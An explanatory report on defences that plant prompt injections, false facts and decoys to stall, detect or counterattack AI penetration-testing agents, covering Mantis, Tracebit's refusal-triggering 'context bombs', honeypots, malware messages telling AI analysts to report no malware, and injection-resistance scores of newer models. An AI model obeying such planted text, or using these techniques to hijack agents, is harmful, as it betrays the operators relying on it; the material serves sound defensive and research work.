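Pasquini and colleagues tested three agents: AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and a version of PentestGPT that they modified to run without a person. The main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though HackingBuddyGPT supported only GPT-4o. The targets were three practice machines that the training company HackTheBox rates very easy. The agent received only the machine's address and had 30 rounds to find a secret file. The researchers ran each setup ten times.

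The agents found the file in 134 of 150 runs (89%) without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis achieved its sabotage goal in about 95% of the runs where it was used. That goal was to gain working control of the agent's machine in counterattack mode and, in stalling mode, to keep the agent among the fake folders until its rounds ran out.

Easy machines put Mantis at a disadvantage, because the agent could quickly find the real flaw instead of the decoy. They also made the comparison meaningful, since Mantis could not have lowered the success rate on two harder machines, where the modified PentestGPT failed all ten attempts without any defence.

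The outcome depended on whether the agent reached the decoy or the real flaw first. With the file-server decoy, runs lasted four or five rounds on average, while undefended attacks took between 4.5 and 20 rounds, depending on the agent and machine. The website decoy was less reliable because agents often made mistakes when they first tried to exploit it. After repeated failures, some moved on to the real service and never saw the payload.

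These results are for models from 2024, and Pasquini's later work describes such injections as mostly ineffective now. Pasquini and colleagues already expected attackers to adapt, for example by telling agents to avoid known decoys. They argued that the defence would still be worthwhile if it forced attackers to put a person back in charge, because that would make attacks slower and more expensive.

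### Cloak, Honey, Trap

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues relied mostly on false information. They devised 15 techniques under six strategies, each meant to stop an agent, delay it or reveal its presence.

| Strategy | What the planted text does | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead perception | Claims that the machine has no flaws, or garbles details such as version numbers | Stop or delay |
| Divert attention | Gives false versions or leads the agent to other machines | Stop or delay |
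| Specialised lures | Offers links or credentials that expose an agent when it uses them | Detect |
| Corrupt the model's work | Floods the agent with false leads, sends it in circles or makes it produce nonsense | Stop or delay |
| Manipulate its role | Triggers a refusal or changes the agent's task | Stop |
| Force it to run code | Leads the agent to run a program that raises an alarm, wastes computing time or gives the defender access | Stop, delay or detect |

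One lure was an email with a link whose address labeled it as a trap. The researchers found that agents often followed such links, whereas a skilled human tester would probably avoid them. A visit to the link therefore suggests that the intruder is an agent.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested individual techniques by writing 249 payloads for their 17 locations, which produced 4,233 test texts. They gave these texts to three agents, each running on four models. The payloads' average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flooding the agent with false leads worked best. Attempts to make the agent run code succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the commands 44% of the time.

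A defender can choose the best combinations of technique and location. With the five strongest techniques in the five best locations, average success ranged from 76% to 87%, depending on the model, but these figures include cases in which the agent merely stored a false fact.

The team then tested complete attacks on 11 practice machines (five easy, four medium and two hard). PentestGPT with GPT-4o attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted payloads. Two certified penetration testers supervised the runs. With the payloads in place, the agent never identified a way in, so Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that the defence protected all 11 machines.

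That figure overstates what the test could show. Without the defence, the agent never gained initial access to four of the machines, including both hard ones, so the evidence that the payloads prevented a break-in comes from the other seven. On those, the results with and without the defence differ clearly, but the experiment covers only one agent and one model.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried to defeat their own traps by giving PentestGPT various protections, some trained on 2,000 examples of safe and trapped text. The test examples were reworded versions of the training examples, which should have favoured the attacker.

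| Protection added to the agent | Traps that worked | Harmless inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not applicable |
| Relevant extracts from the research paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Examples of similar payloads | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Filter based on word frequencies | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote among the protections | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuning on trapped and safe examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
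| Filter based on a language model | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Optimised defensive text before each input | 0.4% | 99.0% |

Protections that rejected few harmless inputs barely reduced the traps' success, and those that stopped most traps also rejected much of the information the agent needed. The majority vote was the best compromise, but it still discarded a quarter of the harmless inputs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that some trade-off is unavoidable. A newer model might achieve a better trade-off than GPT-4o, but these tests don't show how much better.

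### Text that triggers a refusal

One of the 15 techniques makes the model stop by planting content that it refuses to handle. In one example, a note forbidding penetration tests on the machine led the agent to conclude that it wasn't authorised to continue.

The security company Tracebit, which sells canaries (decoy resources that alert their owner when someone reads them), developed this idea further in 2026. Cox (2026) explains in *Context bombs* that the company wanted to do more than raise an alarm because its canaries had given defenders only about eight minutes' warning in earlier tests. The best models in those tests took a critical action within 14 minutes on average.

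Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts that touch on subjects AI companies restrict. Reading one can be enough to make the model refuse or the provider block the request, so the agent doesn't have to obey it. Dangerous biology was the most effective subject for Western models, while topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best for Chinese models running through Chinese providers. Tracebit found that adding typical prompt-injection wording often strengthened the effect.

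In the July 2026 tests, agents started with low-privilege access to an Amazon Web Services account containing about 300 resources. Tracebit had left ten routes for them to steal data, run code or gain more control. The tests compared the account without decoys to the same account with one decoy secret that contained the text. The results cover 152 runs with five models.

On average, planting the text cut the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access from 57% to 5%. The share that completed any of the ten routes fell from 91% to 15%. Tracebit highlights a different measure for each model:

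| Model | Outcome | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack route | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack route | 80% | 22% |

Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results and has added the feature to its product. Most texts that triggered a refusal on their own failed in the middle of an attack, when the model had read tens of thousands of tokens, so Tracebit screened many candidates in a smaller simulation and ran the full test with those that worked. The figures therefore describe the best texts it found for these models and providers, and they could change if either the models' or the providers' safeguards change.

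The texts were also in stored secrets, which an agent could read only after getting into the account. Tracebit designed them to be short enough for places such as DNS records, but didn't put any there in the full test. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a recon agent found one while scanning from outside.

In *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that the method works only on agents with safeguards to trigger. He expects more attackers to run models locally without safeguards. Running a model locally also avoids any filter that a provider applies. Tracebit hadn't tested models with their safeguards removed, so its results don't answer the objection. The objection applies less to false facts, because they mislead the agent about the target and don't need the model to refuse anything.

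### Decoys that don't rely on injected instructions

Tracebit's next study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), focused on deception. It tested nine techniques, including fake documents, slow services and false attack routes, across seven models and 773 runs. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so the results don't depend on the safeguards behind the July figures.

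Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs, even though every run included ordinary canaries. With all nine techniques in place, they did so in 13 of 70 runs. A single fake penetration-test report, which described real targets as canaries, was almost as effective against some models. Successful runs across four models fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the warning as true and left the real flaws alone.

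Astra, the strongest model in the combined test, still reached an objective in eight of ten runs. Its average run grew from 9 to 81 minutes, and its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The longer runs give defenders more time to respond, but an attacker with enough money may accept the delay. Tracebit says more capable models are already harder to deceive.

Attackers can also tell agents to look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites tests in which the Rouxii agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. But an agent that avoids suspected decoys may also avoid a real target that a defender has disguised as one, as Tracebit's fake report shows.

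A decoy protects the real system only while the agent pursues the decoy instead. AgentTrap, the decoy that prompted agents for their API keys, ran beside a website with a real flaw. Agents exploited that flaw in 95.8% of runs without a defence and in 79.2% of runs with the adaptive version of AgentTrap. Wang and colleagues put the decoy at addresses that normal users never visit but scanners can find. The agents could examine it and then return to the real flaw.

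Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, remove that option. Before an attack, a language model reads the website's source code and plans fake pages and credentials. A program then watches requests and marks a visitor as suspicious if it sees signs of reconnaissance, such as a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if the visitor opens a fake page, uses a planted credential or attacks a likely weak point. From then on, it sends all of that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the website.

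Roh and colleagues tested this defence on 40 websites with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, the framework that Google had seen in real intrusions, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 other websites not used to design the defence, it cut ARTEX's compromises from 15 to zero. The researchers had told both attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

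In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended websites, its attack worked on the copy. The defence had redirected the attack without making ARTEX less capable. ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

The main risk is that an attack succeeds before the program confirms the attacker. For ARTEX, confirmation usually took five or six requests and less than half a minute. The test also gave each attacker a fixed identity, but a real intruder could change address and start again as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues didn't compare redirecting confirmed attackers with blocking them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the copy adds protection.

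Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested what decoys add once the owner has fixed the flaw. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a working key. A small, four-billion-parameter model attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions. The model exported the records every time when the page leaked the working key and never when the page was removed. It also failed every time when the page supplied a fake key, but the service identified it and cut it off in 19 of those 20 sessions.

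In this experiment, fixing the flaw provided all the protection and the decoy added detection. An owner who knows about a flaw should therefore fix it first. The studies of Mantis and the isolated copy concern flaws the owner doesn't know about and so can't fix.

Ghifiardi also found that an agent can ignore a decoy when a real flaw is easier to use. In two exploratory sessions, a larger model read a leaked key and exported the records in six requests without touching the nearby decoys. Placing the fake key where the real leak had been worked much better.

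### The legal limits of a counterattack

US law treats a false banner on a company's own server differently from a program that takes over an attacker's computer. In *On Hacking Back*, Schneier (2025) quotes former Justice Department attorney John Carlin, who defines a hack back as a response that includes a counterattack to engage with, disable or collect evidence about an attacker. Carlin concludes that some purely defensive measures are lawful if they affect only the victim's own systems or data. Accessing or damaging the attacker's systems without government authorisation is probably illegal.

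Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, make a similar distinction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A company can generally run a honeypot on its own network and record what an intruder sends. It takes a legal risk if it installs tracking software on the intruder's device or plants a file that keeps reporting after the intruder has taken it.

By this standard, Mantis's stalling mode is probably permitted, since the fake folders stay on the defender's server. Its counterattack mode is a hack back. The defender would have deceived the attacker's agent into running the program, though the defender might argue that the agent chose to run it. Raghavan and colleagues warn, in a discussion of criminal forums, that access obtained through deception may still count as unauthorised.

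The law is less clear about the injection itself. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that gaps in cybercrime law leave indirect prompt injection uncovered. A further problem is what defenders may do with a key that an agent sends to AgentTrap's decoy. Recording the key resembles ordinary honeypot monitoring, since the decoy only receives it, but using it to enter the attacker's account would be much harder to justify.

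A counterattack can also harm people who had no part in the attack. Raghavan and colleagues point out that attackers often work through hijacked company servers, university networks and personal devices. If the agent runs on one of these, the defender takes control of another victim's machine, and that victim could sue. Aspen Digital's *so you want to hack back* adds that the attacker may retaliate and start a cycle of escalation.

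Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge these legal and ethical problems, and they confined their tests to isolated machines. They also note that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, which would limit what the defender gains. A counterattack may therefore be less useful against more capable attackers.

In August 2026, the US government made a narrow set of counterattacks lawful. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that lets vetted companies act against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Officials must approve each operation, and each company must put up at least $1 million that it can lose if it breaks its agreement. If an operation reaches an American's computer by mistake, the company must stop and report it.

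An automatic trap like Mantis doesn't fit these conditions well, because it counterattacks whoever exploits its decoy, before anyone has established who they are or which country their machine is in. Cooley also warns that approval under the programme gives no protection from foreign law, and that it's unclear whether people harmed by an operation could still sue in the United States.

### The risk to authorised testers

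Mantis treats the exploitation of a decoy as proof of bad intent. This separates intruders from ordinary visitors, but not from authorised testers, whose job is to exploit flaws. The odds that an agent is hostile after it exploits a decoy are:

odds(hostile | exploit) = odds(hostile) × P(exploit | hostile) / P(exploit | authorised)

Here, the odds compare hostile agents with authorised ones. If both kinds exploit the decoy equally often, the last fraction is 1, and the defender can't use the exploit to tell them apart. A company that receives equal numbers of both would then be wrong half the time if it treated every agent that exploited the decoy as hostile.

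The harm from a mistake depends on the payload. Text that triggers a refusal can end a paid test early, and a fake report can make the tester skip a real flaw. A counterattack could give the company control of a contractor's or bug hunter's machine, including data from other clients. A person supervising the agent may not notice the payload, because Mantis hides it from human readers.

A company can tell hired testers about its decoys or exempt their IP addresses. That is harder with bug hunters, who may arrive unannounced. Exempting testers could also weaken the test, because they wouldn't see the same system as an intruder.

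A company's own AI agents can also fall into the traps. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the one on the decoy page, and the service cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends temporary responses that affect only the agent concerned, such as the 15-minute block used in the study. In Roh and colleagues' system, a visitor wrongly identified as an attacker would stay on the fake website indefinitely. An automated test browser was never sent there in 117 recorded runs, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files. Roh and colleagues therefore advise operators to expect some mistakes and keep a way to release people.

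Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect other companies' models but not the defender's own, and placing them where an agent looking for one particular secret is unlikely to read them. Neither precaution protects an authorised tester who uses the same model as an attacker and has instructions to search everything.

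## Has it been seen outside the laboratory?

No public report appears to confirm that a hostile target steered a recon agent during an actual test or intrusion, although AI agents scan real systems and people plant text for AI tools on real systems. The closest evidence comes from a honeypot where a few unidentified visitors followed instructions in planted text.

### Counting agents with a honeypot

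In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe an attempt to find attacking agents on the open internet. They adapted Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a machine with SSH login, and planted payloads in the login banner, the output of common commands and some files. The honeypot ran at ten addresses in several countries. To attract intruders, they gave it domain names that suggested sensitive systems and listed it on Shodan and Censys.

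The payloads contained harmless instructions that a conventional bot couldn't follow, such as to run a made-up command that included the answer to a general-knowledge question. A person could follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. In their own tests, GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most conventional bots were just as fast as the agents, so the researchers needed both tests. If a visitor complied, it received a second payload with instructions to reveal its original instructions.

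In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. One visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the first payload, but didn't reveal its own instructions. Another often took more than ten seconds to respond, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person who happened to comply.

The latest available count on the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* runs into December 2025. It shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that Palisade calls confirmed because they passed both tests. That is about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and ten came from just three of those addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

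The researchers observed commands and response times, and inferred from them that a language model was involved. They never saw the model or its harness. The count also misses agents that ignore the payload:

D = N × c

The count of detected agents leaves out those that visited but did not comply. If only one in ten complied, 14 detections would imply that about 140 agents visited. The count could also miss a slow reasoning model that complied but failed the timing test. The number of interactions is also a poor basis for comparison, because one conventional bot can make thousands of them. The count predates the intrusions that Google and others reported in the autumn of 2026.

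A smaller trial used a web honeypot. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, the honeypot recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched between tools, changed strategy partway through and picked up fake credentials from comments in the page source. The researcher inferred from this behaviour that the visitor was an AI agent. But many people share a Tor exit point, and a conventional script can also search comments for passwords. Even if the visitor was an agent, taking fake credentials doesn't show that it would follow a planted instruction.

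### Logs from attackers' agents

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case with much stronger evidence. An attacker's agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, exposing its session logs and configuration files. These files showed that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and giving it tasks through the messaging app Telegram.

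In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 84 systems running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Its attacks failed, so it compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a workflow program with more than 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the unprotected upload form that the attack required. Working manually, the attacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

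The logs show which model and harness the attacker used. Unit 42 partly inferred that the agent worked alone. It recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task, but it can't rule out that some existed.

Unit 42 doesn't report that any target tried to steer the agent. But according to the logs, the agent based decisions on text that outsiders could have falsified. The agent chose n8n partly because a public repository of attack code had many stars (user endorsements), and it selected machines by the version numbers they returned.

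Investigators recovered similar logs in a second case, described in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex on a hacked server and used them for reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft. The logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. Logs this complete could show whether a target's text had changed an agent's plan, but in both cases investigators got them only because they gained access to the attacker's working files. A defender who can see only the targeted system has to infer the model and harness from requests and commands, as *Say Shibboleth* notes.

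### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Malware authors have already planted text aimed at security tools that use language models. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malicious program that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The program, which its author called Skynet, contained instructions for any model analysing the code to drop its task and report that it had found no malware.

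Check Point Research tested the message on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored it. The program seemed unfinished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected to the screen without sending it anywhere. The researchers say they can only speculate about why the program's author included the message.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a more elaborate example from a year later, a malicious Mac program with 38 fake system messages built to make an AI analysis tool stop or refuse its work. SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, links the program to North Korea with high confidence. It observed the messages directly, but inferred their purpose and the link to North Korea from the program's contents and its resemblance to other malware. Tracebit also cites a report by the security company Socket of text found in the wild that was designed to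 trigger a model's safety refusals.

These malware samples show that attackers are interested in misleading AI security tools, but they don't show anyone targeting recon agents. An AI malware analyst and a recon agent both have to read material that an opponent wrote, but the analyst examines a file, often without contacting its author, while the recon agent talks to a live server that can adapt its replies.

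Criminals also advertise tools for indirect prompt injection against AI assistants and agentic applications. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found such tools and services on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint inferred from the discussions and advertisements it observed that attackers are preparing to use the tools, but the advertisements don't show that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

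### How common is planted text?

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best count for the web. In their sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they found planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. They found many more hosts by searching Shodan and Censys for suspicious phrases, but results selected this way can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

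The full collection covers 2,042 hosts. About half (1,018) used the same template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. This suggests that many came from a single operator or a shared server configuration, though the researchers found no direct evidence of coordination.

The researchers read groups of similar instructions and inferred their aims. An instruction could have more than one aim, so the rows below overlap.

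| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce useless output | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Make the model issue a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

The apparent targets were mainly data scrapers, along with search engines, customer-support agents, hiring tools and general-purpose agents. Security testers were not a separate category. A recon agent that visits one of these sites will read the text even if the author wrote it for a scraper. The closest examples to a trap for recon agents were 598 instructions, on 18 hosts, for AI visitors to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal themselves.

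Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Only 220 instructions, on 81 hosts, were in comments or other user posts. Outsiders therefore do plant instructions on other people's sites, but this is uncommon, at least on public pages. Many instructions also stay in place for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions.

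Google searched Common Crawl for known prompt injection phrases, classified the matches with a Gemini model and had people check the results. In April 2026, it reported that most of the planted text was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, a trap that could also waste a recon agent's time.

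Google found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files, mostly simple experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports further examples from the company's own monitoring. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither company estimated how common planted text is across the web.

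These searches look for text worded as instructions, so they miss false facts. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, partly for this reason and partly because they relied on mostly English phrases.

No internet-wide count of prompt injections appears to cover SSH banners, certificate fields or DNS text records. Shodan and Censys already collect banners and certificates from across the internet, so researchers could search that data for explicit instructions to AI agents.

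### Incident and vulnerability records

Incident databases can make attacks on AI tools seem more successful than the evidence shows. PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* lists Skynet as an incident, although the same entry notes that the injection didn't work on the models tested. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes the fake messages as causing AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, whereas SentinelLABS's own summary says only that they were built to do so.

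The two GitHub advisories on CAI describe how a hostile target could run commands through the agent, but they don't show that this has happened outside the laboratory. An advisory warns users about a flaw that someone could exploit, even if no one has yet done so.

To confirm that a target had steered a recon agent, an investigator would need evidence from both sides:

| What the investigator must show | Where the evidence is |
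|---|---|
| The visitor was an AI agent | The operator knows; the target can only infer it |
| The payload reached the model | The target knows what it sent; the harness's log shows what the model read |
| The payload changed the agent's behaviour | The agent's log, ideally compared with a run without the payload |
| The change caused harm | Usually the operator's systems or the test report |

The three confirmed sessions in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot come closest to meeting these conditions. A visitor that answers a question planted in a banner has probably read the banner and acted on it. But the researchers could see only the honeypot's side of each session, and the action was harmless. If the visitors were agents, the sessions show that planted text can briefly redirect an agent outside the laboratory, but not that it can make one reveal its operator's secrets or miss a serious flaw.

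### Why cases might stay hidden

A service that the agent skips may be missing from the report, as with the panel on port 8443. If the agent reports a false finding, the tester may mistake it for an ordinary model error. By the time anyone investigates, the hostile server may have removed the payload, and the harness may have kept only a summary of what the agent read.

Even an operator who discovers the cause has reasons to keep quiet. A testing company would have to tell clients that its agent had exposed their data or missed a flaw, and its contracts may forbid it from publishing the details. Criminals won't report that a target hijacked their agent. A defender who reported taking over an intruder's machine might be admitting to a crime. These are inferences from incentives, since nobody has measured how often such cases go unreported.

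The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. If each case independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, 100 cases would have a 37% chance of producing no report. If each had a 10% chance, the figure would be below 0.003%. The true chance of disclosure is unknown, but it is probably higher for honeypots, whose operators record everything and want to publish, than for failed commercial tests. Public reports may therefore overrepresent agents caught by defenders and underrepresent hired testers misled by hostile targets.

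## Do newer models resist it?

Newer models follow planted instructions much less often than the models in the best-known experiments on security agents, but they still act on false facts. Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* used models from 2024. The CAI experiment, which had a 91.4% success rate, used an unnamed model in 2025. AI companies have since released several generations of models and trained them to resist prompt injection.

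Most of the newer measurements concern office assistants, coding tools and web browsers. They show whether resistance to planted instructions has improved, but they don't give a success rate for recon agents.

### Results in system cards

AI companies report a new model's safety tests in a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model controlled a web browser. One VentureBeat article gives browser results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and another covers Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 from the security company Gray Swan.

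*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's robustness score for a model released in October. Higher scores are better. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.87% succeeded.

| Model | Test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
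| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | Rate per try | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | Rate per try | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
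| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | Overall result | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | Overall score | About 2.87% |

Each test has its own attacks and scoring, so comparing models within one test is more informative than ranking them across the table. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. Opus 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's general test. The models themselves have therefore become harder to steer with planted instructions.

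The setting can matter as much as the model. Attackers failed in all 200 tries against Opus 4.6 in the coding environment, but succeeded on the first try 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface. Neither figure is a good estimate for a recon agent, which works through a shell as a coding agent does but spends most of its time reading text from a party that may be hostile.

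Safeguards around the model account for most of the drop from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser test of Opus 4.8. An operator who connects the same model to an open-source testing harness may not get those safeguards, and should expect a rate closer to the unprotected one.

If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't pick attacks at random, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often.

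In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The lower score is the relevant one, because a hostile target can use only the indirect route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, which failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

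The table leaves out the companies' newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2's system card has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. Professional testers may instead use Mythos 5.2, which organisations doing defensive security work can apply for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. A score for Fable with those safeguards on may not hold for Mythos.

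### One try or many?

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured this effect in experiments first published in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time.

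The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. In each scenario, the agent is doing an ordinary task for its user, such as handling email, when it reads data containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

CAISI's staff chose five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one try each and 80% with 25 tries each.

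If every attack had a 57% chance on every independent try, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The average stopped at 80% because some attacks were much harder than others. For n attacks with different chances pᵢ, the average share that succeed at least once in k tries is:

P(k) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

An attack with a 10% chance of working on each try has a 93% chance of working at least once in 25 tries, but repetition doesn't help an attack that can never work. The average success rate therefore rises quickly as the moderately difficult attacks succeed, then levels off.

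Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding on each try, 38% would succeed within 10 tries and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The risk from a persistent attacker is therefore higher than the single-try rate, but lower than the rate calculated by assuming every try has the same independent chance.

The same results can also give very different success rates depending on whether the tester counts tries or scenarios. Suppose a tester makes 10 tries in each of 100 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 tries succeed. The rate per try is 2%. The rate per scenario, which counts scenarios where the attack worked at least once, is 20% if the successes fall in 20 different scenarios but only 2% if they all fall in two. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 reports both rates, and VentureBeat calls the rate per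 scenario the harder measure.

The operator of a hostile target usually gets more than one try at prompt injection. A recon agent may read a server's banner, its headers, dozens of pages and several error messages in one session, and the operator can put a different payload in each. The extra tries take almost no effort, though they are no more independent than tries on different hosts.

An average can also hide which attacks do the most harm. In CAISI's tests, telling the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address was among the more successful attacks and potentially among the most harmful, since it would let the attacker run any code on the user's computer. To test this, CAISI had to add the task to AgentDojo and give the agent a command line, which recon agents already have.

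### Attacks designed for the model

Besides repeating a payload, an attacker can change it after it fails. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which simulate banking, travel booking and workplace chat. This suggests that attackers may not need to know the details of the system they target. The operator of a hostile server can't see a visiting agent's harness or context, but can test attacks on the same model in a simulated setup and then plant the ones that worked on the server.

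A test with a fixed list of payloads measures resistance to attacks that developers already know and may have trained the model to refuse. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link the model to outside services. A high score on such a test is a minimum requirement, but a new attack can still succeed.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including detectors that screen tool output, prompts that warn the model about planted commands, and extra training. They designed an adaptive attack for each defence, using knowledge of that defence. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

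One of the tested agents, based on Llama 3, fell for only 9% of the original attacks without a defence. Adding defences lowered that rate, but adaptive attacks tailored to the defended agent raised it above 50%.

That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the internals of the model and the defence. An attacker can get that access to an open model by downloading it, but not to Claude or GPT-6. The test also used only 100 cases and didn't measure how much the defences disrupted normal work.

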